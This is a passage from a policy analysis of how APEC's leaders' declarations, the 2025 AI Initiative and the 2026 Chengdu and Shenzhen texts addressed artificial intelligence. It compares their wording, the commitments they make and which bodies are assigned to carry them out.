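The first three declarations do not mention AI, but it would be unfair to make much of that. Leaders met online in 2020 and 2021 and were concerned with the pandemic, and the Bangkok summit ended eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject for heads of government. Still, AI was already familiar to APEC. Russia had tried to get it into the Roadmap in 2017, and the 2020 Work Program mentions it.

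The Bangkok declaration had the most enthusiastic wording of the three. Leaders spoke of "unlocking exponential growth" and said they would encourage APEC, which they themselves direct, to "incubate more cutting-edge and comprehensive cooperation initiatives" on the digital economy.

### Golden Gate

The omission of AI from the leaders' 2023 declaration is harder to explain, because ChatGPT was almost a year old when they met in San Francisco on 16 and 17 November. The host was the United States, home to OpenAI and most of its main rivals. It had held a Digital Month in Seattle that year, where AI was among the subjects discussed. ABAC (2023), the business council that advises the leaders, described AI's potential effects as "transformative" and accelerating. Lawder and Brunnstrom, in *APEC leaders divided on Ukraine, Gaza, back WTO reform*, reported that President Joe Biden urged the other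 leaders in person to make sure AI brought change for the better and did not lead to the abuse of workers.

The declaration mentioned none of this by name. To "unlock the full potential of digital technology", share its benefits fairly and mitigate risks, leaders promised to explore a joint policy response, promote international cooperation and "welcome a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology".

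Most of that sentence appears to come from the G20, the group of large economies, whose leaders had met in New Delhi two months before. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) reproduces the original, which begins "To unlock the full potential of AI, equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks" and ends with a promise to promote cooperation and further discussion on "international governance for AI". The two sentences are too similar for coincidence, but APEC's uses "digital technology" wherever the G20's has "AI".

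No public record shows who wanted the change. Nine APEC members, including the United States, China and Russia, also belong to the G20, so they had accepted the original wording in September. One of the other twelve may have objected, or one of the nine may have been willing to discuss AI governance in the G20 but not in a trade forum. The drafters may also have wanted a broader term, though few people were asking for a general discussion on governing "digital technology" in late 2023.

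APEC's foreign and trade ministers had met in the same city on 14 and 15 November and, in their *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2023), took note of that year's "discussions on artificial intelligence", so members cannot have objected to the term itself. They may have found it harder to agree, at the level of leaders, that APEC should have a role in governing AI. Leaders were also willing to name specific technologies. In the same paragraph of their declaration, they listed cloud computing among the areas for work under the Roadmap, although members had removed a reference to it from the Roadmap in 2017.

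The Golden Gate Declaration is balanced on AI's benefits and risks but has little substance on either. It gives no example of a risk. The benefits are to be shared "equitably", and the practical measures nearby are about skills, digital infrastructure and consumer protection. APEC's leaders borrowed a sentence from the G20 but went further than its promise of cooperation and discussion. They said they would look into a policy response of their own, much as the business council had asked them to do on generative AI. They did not say who should do this, and the declaration does not mention the DESG, which was the obvious candidate.

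The paragraph also contains the only digital target with a deadline in the five declarations, a commitment to halve the gender digital divide by 2030, "taking into account different domestic circumstances". It does not name a body to do the work either.

### What followed in 2024

The follow-up was mostly discussion. Peru held a Digital Week in place of Seattle's Digital Month, and South Korea proposed its project on AI in trade. In APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2024), ministers commended the year's exchanges on the "benefits and challenges" of AI and looked forward to more of them. They also encouraged members to "contribute to the relevant ongoing international discussions" on AI "as appropriate". This suggestion is sensible, but it directs members to other forums and sets no task for APEC itself.

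Two days later, in Lima, leaders named AI for the first time in these five years. They recognised its potential for innovation and growth and for "transforming various aspects of daily life across our economies". The ministers had said almost exactly the same, but had also mentioned challenges, which the leaders left out. The leaders also dropped the Golden Gate Declaration's phrase about a concerted policy response and its general reference to mitigating risks. The Lima text calls for a "safer" digital ecosystem and recognises the importance of protecting personal data, but it does not connect these concerns with AI.

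### More mentions, but no firmer commitments

Over the five years, the number of declarations that mention AI went from none to one, but the commitments did not get firmer. To "recognise" the potential of something is weaker than "will explore" because it only states an opinion, and a government can comply with it without taking any action.

The wording on the Roadmap, under which most of APEC's AI work took place, did not get firmer either. Leaders did not mention the Roadmap in the Kuala Lumpur Declaration. In 2021 and 2022 they said they "will accelerate" its implementation, but in 2023 they only encouraged economies to accelerate their efforts. In 2024 they were "committed to advancing digital transformation", with the Roadmap as one means of doing so. "Committed" is a strong word, but they applied it to a process that was going to continue anyway. Leaders repeated the Vision's wording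 on data every year. The 2030 target for the gender digital divide appeared only once, although leaders still said in 2024 that they wanted to reduce the divide.

None of the five declarations said who should act on AI or set a date for doing so. APEC's declarations are non-binding and need every member's agreement, but leaders still gave firm instructions on other matters. At Kuala Lumpur they told senior officials to produce a plan for the Vision by 2021, and the officials did. In Bangkok they told officials to report to ministers in the following years on the work plan for a regional free trade area. In 2021, 2022 and 2023 they aimed to carry out a roadmap on services in full by 2025. Each of these instructions said who should act or set a date, so it was possible to check later what had been done.

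A better defence of the Lima sentence is that a host needs agreed language to build on, and it is easier to propose an AI plan to leaders who have already said something favourable about AI. That may well have helped South Korea, the 2025 host, but the help would have been modest because the sentence contains no hint of what such a plan should do.

Malaysia, APEC's host when leaders adopted the Vision, was still asking for something more concrete at the end of October 2025. According to The Star's *M'sia urges APEC economies to translate Putrajaya Vision 2040 into targeted, practical* (2025), its delegation told an APEC meeting that the forum should develop basic AI guidelines, with transparency checklists and self-assessment tools for companies or governments. It also wanted more consistent regulation and clear rules on cross-border data, both of which had been in the Roadmap since 2017.

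## What the AI Initiative and the AI meetings take from the earlier frameworks

The AI Initiative that leaders adopted at Gyeongju a few days later is a short plan for spreading the use of AI, training people to work with it and building the infrastructure it needs. It sets no rules for AI and does not include the guidelines or checklists that Malaysia wanted.

### Three objectives and twelve actions

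In the text of the Initiative, which APEC (2025) published with the other leaders' documents, leaders set three objectives:

- economic growth, by advancing AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all";
- fuller participation by every member in the shift to AI, through cooperation and training;
- AI development supported by energy, efficient technologies and investment in resilient infrastructure.

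Leaders then declared that these objectives "align with" their commitment to the Putrajaya Vision, including the Aotearoa Plan and the Roadmap. The connection is loose, because almost any plan to promote a technology would align with such broad documents, and leaders did not assign the Initiative to particular focus areas.

Three goals with twelve "targeted actions" follow the objectives. None of the actions includes a number or a date, and their usual verbs are "encourage", "promote", "share" and "support". The table matches each action to the focus area it most resembles. The matches are approximate, and some actions could fit two or three areas.

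| Goal | Action | Closest focus area |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI transformation | Voluntary reviews of AI readiness and impact | 9. Baseline measurements |
| A | Collaboration with companies and others | 6. Innovation and enabling technologies |
| A | Exchange of policies and best practice | 5. Regulatory coherence and cooperation |
| A | Secure and reliable adoption | 7. Trust and security |
| B. AI capacities | AI tools and skills in the public sector | 6. Innovation and enabling technologies |
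| B | AI adoption and literacy in business | 6. Innovation and enabling technologies |
| B | Lifelong learning and retraining of workers | 10. Inclusiveness |
| B | Public literacy and consumer trust | 10. Inclusiveness |
| B | Regional cooperation on training | 10. Inclusiveness |
| C. Infrastructure investment | Public policy on networks and AI infrastructure | 1. Digital infrastructure |
| C | Private investment, and AI in energy systems | 1. Digital infrastructure |
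| C | Dialogue on investment | 1. Digital infrastructure |

Most of the AI Initiative could have gone under the Roadmap without a new document, but it only partly matches the Roadmap's area 5. That area aims for both "greater alignment" of regulation and "mutual understanding". The Initiative keeps only the second aim, as an exchange of policies "aimed at AI development and adoption".

Areas 2 (interoperability), 8 (data flows) and 11 (digital trade) have no real counterpart in the Initiative. It refers to data only in connection with data centres and the network capacity needed to meet "demand for data". The word "privacy" does not appear, and neither does "trade", which is odd for a plan adopted by a trade forum. Data flows had been among the hardest parts of the Roadmap to negotiate, so leaving them out probably made it easier for 21 governments to agree within the year.

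### The new parts

The readiness reviews are new. Leaders encouraged each economy to examine its "current state of AI development and adoption" and pick priorities. These reviews come closest to the self-assessment tools Malaysia wanted, but they have no common method, and economies need not conduct or publish them. Outside tools exist, and 鄭 and colleagues recorded that the consultancy Access Partnership presented one at Incheon in July 2025, a toolkit for assessing how ready an economy is to govern AI.

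Energy is the larger addition. None of the Roadmap's eleven headings covers it, but goal C includes power sources and grids as well as cloud computing and data centres. Energy had also come up at Incheon, in a session on AI's environmental impact. New Zealand, which gets more than 80 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, said it was seeking foreign investment in renewables and the grid. China reported 246 national-level green data centres. Amazon's cloud business asked for APEC standards on sustainability and for policies that support cross-border purchases of green power.

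The Initiative is much vaguer than that discussion. It calls for infrastructure that is "energy and resource-efficient" and for AI that helps to manage energy systems. It doesn't mention APEC's targets on renewable energy and energy intensity, although new data centres directly affect both. Those targets are in the Aotearoa Plan, with which the Initiative is supposed to align.

South Korea also used the Initiative to announce an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and sharing information. Leaders "acknowledge" the decision, but under the text South Korea will fund and run the center itself, so APEC does not pay for or control it.

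### Borrowed sentences

Much of the Initiative's wording comes from the statement that digital and AI ministers issued at Incheon in August 2025, three months earlier. The passage on upgrading infrastructure to meet "demand for data" is nearly identical in both, as is the call for a balanced, "human-centered" approach to the workforce.

According to APEC, the ministers called "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" the key to realising the benefits of digitalisation. The leaders' version of the list omits only "safety". Neither that word nor "risk" appears anywhere in the Initiative, although the ministers had used both. The drafters may have thought that "security" was enough, or a member may have objected. Leaders had also been less cautious about AI than their ministers at Lima in 2024.

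For data, the ministers went back further, to the Vision. At Incheon they promised to keep working together on data flows and on trust in digital transactions, using the Vision's wording for both. APEC's statement from the second digital and AI ministerial meeting, in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026, repeats the Incheon sentence word for word. It moves the sentence from the section on safety and security to the one on connectivity, even though the Chengdu statement has a section on trust.

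The next day, members went a little further at a high-level forum on AI in the same city. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), they said they would work to facilitate cross-border data flows, "which are critical to AI development". The statement connects AI with the data it depends on, which the Initiative had not done. Like the Roadmap, the statement leaves open whether developers may train models on data from abroad.

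| Text | Earlier frameworks named | Wording on data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, Incheon, August 2025 | Vision, Aotearoa Plan, Roadmap | "facilitating the flow of data" |
| AI Initiative, November 2025 | Vision, Aotearoa Plan, Roadmap | None |
| Ministers, Chengdu, July 2026 | Vision, Roadmap, AI Initiative | "facilitating the flow of data" |
| AI forum, Chengdu, July 2026 | Vision, Roadmap, AI Initiative | "facilitate cross-border data flows" |
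| Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | Vision, Aotearoa Plan, AI Initiative | "facilitating the flow of data across borders" |
| Leaders' employment statement, November 2026 | Vision, Roadmap, AI Initiative | None |

Neither Chengdu statement names the Aotearoa Plan, but this probably means little. Foreign and trade ministers approved the plan's five-year review in November 2026, according to the Chinese version of the leaders' declaration, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026). The declaration does not indicate whether the review added AI to the plan.

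China held a third meeting, a roundtable on data, in Chengdu on 25 July. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *'APEC 데이터 성장 촉진 고위급 원탁회의' 의장성명 발표...향후 협력 방안 제시* (2026), called it the first high-level APEC meeting devoted to data and said it had widened the discussion from managing data to using it. On this account, privacy and rules for cross-border transfers, previously the centre of APEC's work on data, would become one part of a larger agenda on supplying and using data. But the outcome was a chair's statement, and other members do not necessarily share China's interpretation of it.

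### Which group handles AI

APEC has never made a single group responsible for AI. At the DESG's Incheon meeting, a week before the first digital and AI ministerial, Japan objected that the TELWG was organising the ministerial alone and argued that the DESG should have a more active part in high-level meetings on digital policy. The APEC Secretariat replied that the host decides this according to how its own ministries divide the work. South Korea then explained that its science ministry, which is responsible for AI but not for trade, was in charge of the ministerial.

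It was a practical answer, but it left the division of labour to each year's host. A host whose trade ministry dealt with AI could presumably have chosen the DESG. China told the same meeting that it was considering a 2026 ministerial on digital innovation, with the DESG as the lead forum.

That does not seem to have happened. China's minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, chaired the Chengdu ministerial, and the attendees were again the ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy. In 2025 the ministers noted the business council's work in support of both groups, but in 2026 they mentioned only its support for the TELWG.

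The DESG got more from the AI forum the next day, where members committed to "organizing policy dialogues on AI during the DESG plenary". The DESG had already discussed AI in this way at Incheon, so the commitment mostly confirms existing practice. Still, it assigns an AI task to a specific body, which no APEC leaders' declaration from 2020 to 2024 had done. It sets no deadline and requires no specific result.

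The Initiative divides the work between the DESG and the TELWG. Other APEC groups are "encouraged" to include the Initiative in their plans and to tell both groups what they are doing. The DESG and the TELWG review progress at their yearly joint meeting, with a final review in 2030. The DESG includes the results in its annual Roadmap report to senior officials, after consulting the TELWG.

Reporting AI projects through the Roadmap's annual report is the firmest connection between the Initiative and the older frameworks. The report already existed, so members did not have to create a new body or procedure, and AI projects will reach senior officials every year whether or not the host is interested. But the arrangement has the Roadmap's weaknesses. A count of activities like the DESG's report for 2024 would show how many workshops members held, but not whether anyone was better prepared for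 AI. Members also still disagreed about joint meetings and Roadmap reporting in July 2025.

### The leaders' texts of 2025 and 2026

Leaders adopted the Initiative without transferring the Roadmap's work to it. In the Gyeongju Declaration from the same summit, they said they "remain committed" to the Roadmap and noted the year's work on it "with appreciation" (APEC, 2025).

A year later, APEC leaders met in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November 2026. Their main declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, does not name the Roadmap, which leaders had mentioned in every yearly declaration since 2021. In the English text (APEC, 2026), they commend "APEC's efforts to advance discussions on digital and emerging technologies", including the AI Initiative. This is weak praise for the Initiative, because leaders had adopted it as a plan of action.

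The Roadmap does appear in a second statement from the same day, on technology and employment. In it, leaders commended "prior APEC work, including" the Roadmap and the AI Initiative, which was in its first year and had four more years to run (APEC, 2026). They assigned the follow-up to the Human Resources Development Working Group and told it to report through the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation. The group is a sensible choice, since it was already running projects on AI and work in 2024. But retraining workers for AI is also one of the Initiative's twelve actions, so officials will have to report on the same subject through two channels.

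The employment statement barely mentions AI outside the Initiative's name, and its awkward wording, compared with the Initiative's, suggests that somebody replaced the term. Where the Initiative refers to "digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge", the employment statement has "digital and emerging technologies literacy" and puts the same long phrase in place of "AI" before "knowledge". The "AI transition" that workers must navigate became the "digital and emerging technologies transition".

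The English version of the Shenzhen Outlook similarly uses a broader term where the Chinese version names AI. In English, leaders warn of the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The Chinese version warns of the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", as ministers had in Chengdu. The Chinese translation may have been based on an earlier draft. Leaders had also used "digital technology" in 2023 where the G20 had "AI", and there is no public explanation for either change. The broader term covers AI, so no commitment disappeared, but leaders' views on AI in particular are less clear from Shenzhen than from Gyeongju.

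### What business asked for

The APEC Business Advisory Council had made more specific requests in a letter to the South Korean minister who chaired the first ministerial (ABAC, 2025). It asked members to base their AI rules on risk and make them "interoperable", meaning compatible enough that a company could follow them in several economies without starting afresh in each. It called for a "middle way" between responsible governance and freedom to innovate. It also proposed supervised trials of AI products, voluntary standards written with industry, regional sharing of computing power, and cooperation on AI safety research.

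The Initiative includes some of what the council wanted. It promotes policy exchanges and investment in AI infrastructure, and notes the council's work on such investment. But it leaves out compatible rules, shared computing power and safety research. The council spoke of "sustainable AI infrastructure" in line with climate goals, while leaders asked for "resilient" infrastructure and did not mention the climate.

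Leaders acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy, and in Chengdu the ministers extended the phrase to digital policy as a whole. This does not rule out the council's request, because laws can differ and still be compatible, and the council also opposed "one-size-fits-all mandates". But the official texts do not require governments to consider whether their AI laws will be compatible with other members' laws.

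Companies have an obvious interest in fewer and simpler rules, and the council's letter does not estimate what differing AI laws cost them. But at Incheon APEC's own Policy Support Unit also listed fragmented regulation among members' main difficulties, along with weak enforcement and missing definitions of AI. It recommended common governance principles, a certification scheme and more consistent standards. On this evidence the case for compatible rules is fairly strong, though the low uptake of the Cross-Border Privacy Rules suggests that few companies might use an APEC certificate.

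Other judgments of the AI meetings have been more favorable. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) called the ministers' text an "action framework" for the coming years. Xinhua is the host's state news agency, and its description is hard to reconcile with a text in which ministers "encourage" something nearly 20 times and set no deadline. *APEC Advances Digital Cooperation Through a New Ministerial Statement*, from a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, was more accurate in noting that the statement is not legally binding but may influence later policies. Its claim of a "stronger regional commitment to digital governance" is more doubtful. The ministers were firmer than in 2025 about online scams, expressing "deep concern", but on AI they went from calling for "robust policy and risk management strategies" in 2025 to calling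 mainly for "innovation that addresses these risks" in 2026.

In Chengdu, ministers for the first time encouraged support for open-source models with "strong security assurance" and for the voluntary sharing of AI knowledge and technologies "on mutually acceptable terms". The provision on sharing is a cautious return to technology transfer, which China had tried to get into the Roadmap in 2017.

### The most capable models

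The risks ministers listed in Chengdu were data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". All three involve a person who means harm or a failure to protect data. A highly capable system might also do serious damage that nobody intended, for example by pursuing a task in a way its developers did not foresee. The AI texts of 2025 and 2026 do not address this risk. They contain no requests for developers to test their most powerful models before release or report serious incidents, or for governments to compare their own tests.

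The business council, which does not usually lobby for heavy regulation, asked for cooperation on AI safety research. This is arguably outside a trade forum's remit, and in the Initiative leaders deferred to "appropriate specialized international organizations". The 21 governments are also unlikely to agree on safety standards for advanced AI, since they have difficulty agreeing even on a chair for a privacy subgroup, but cooperation on research would not require common standards. The Initiative does provide for joint research, with the stated purpose "to jointly advance innovation, where appropriate".
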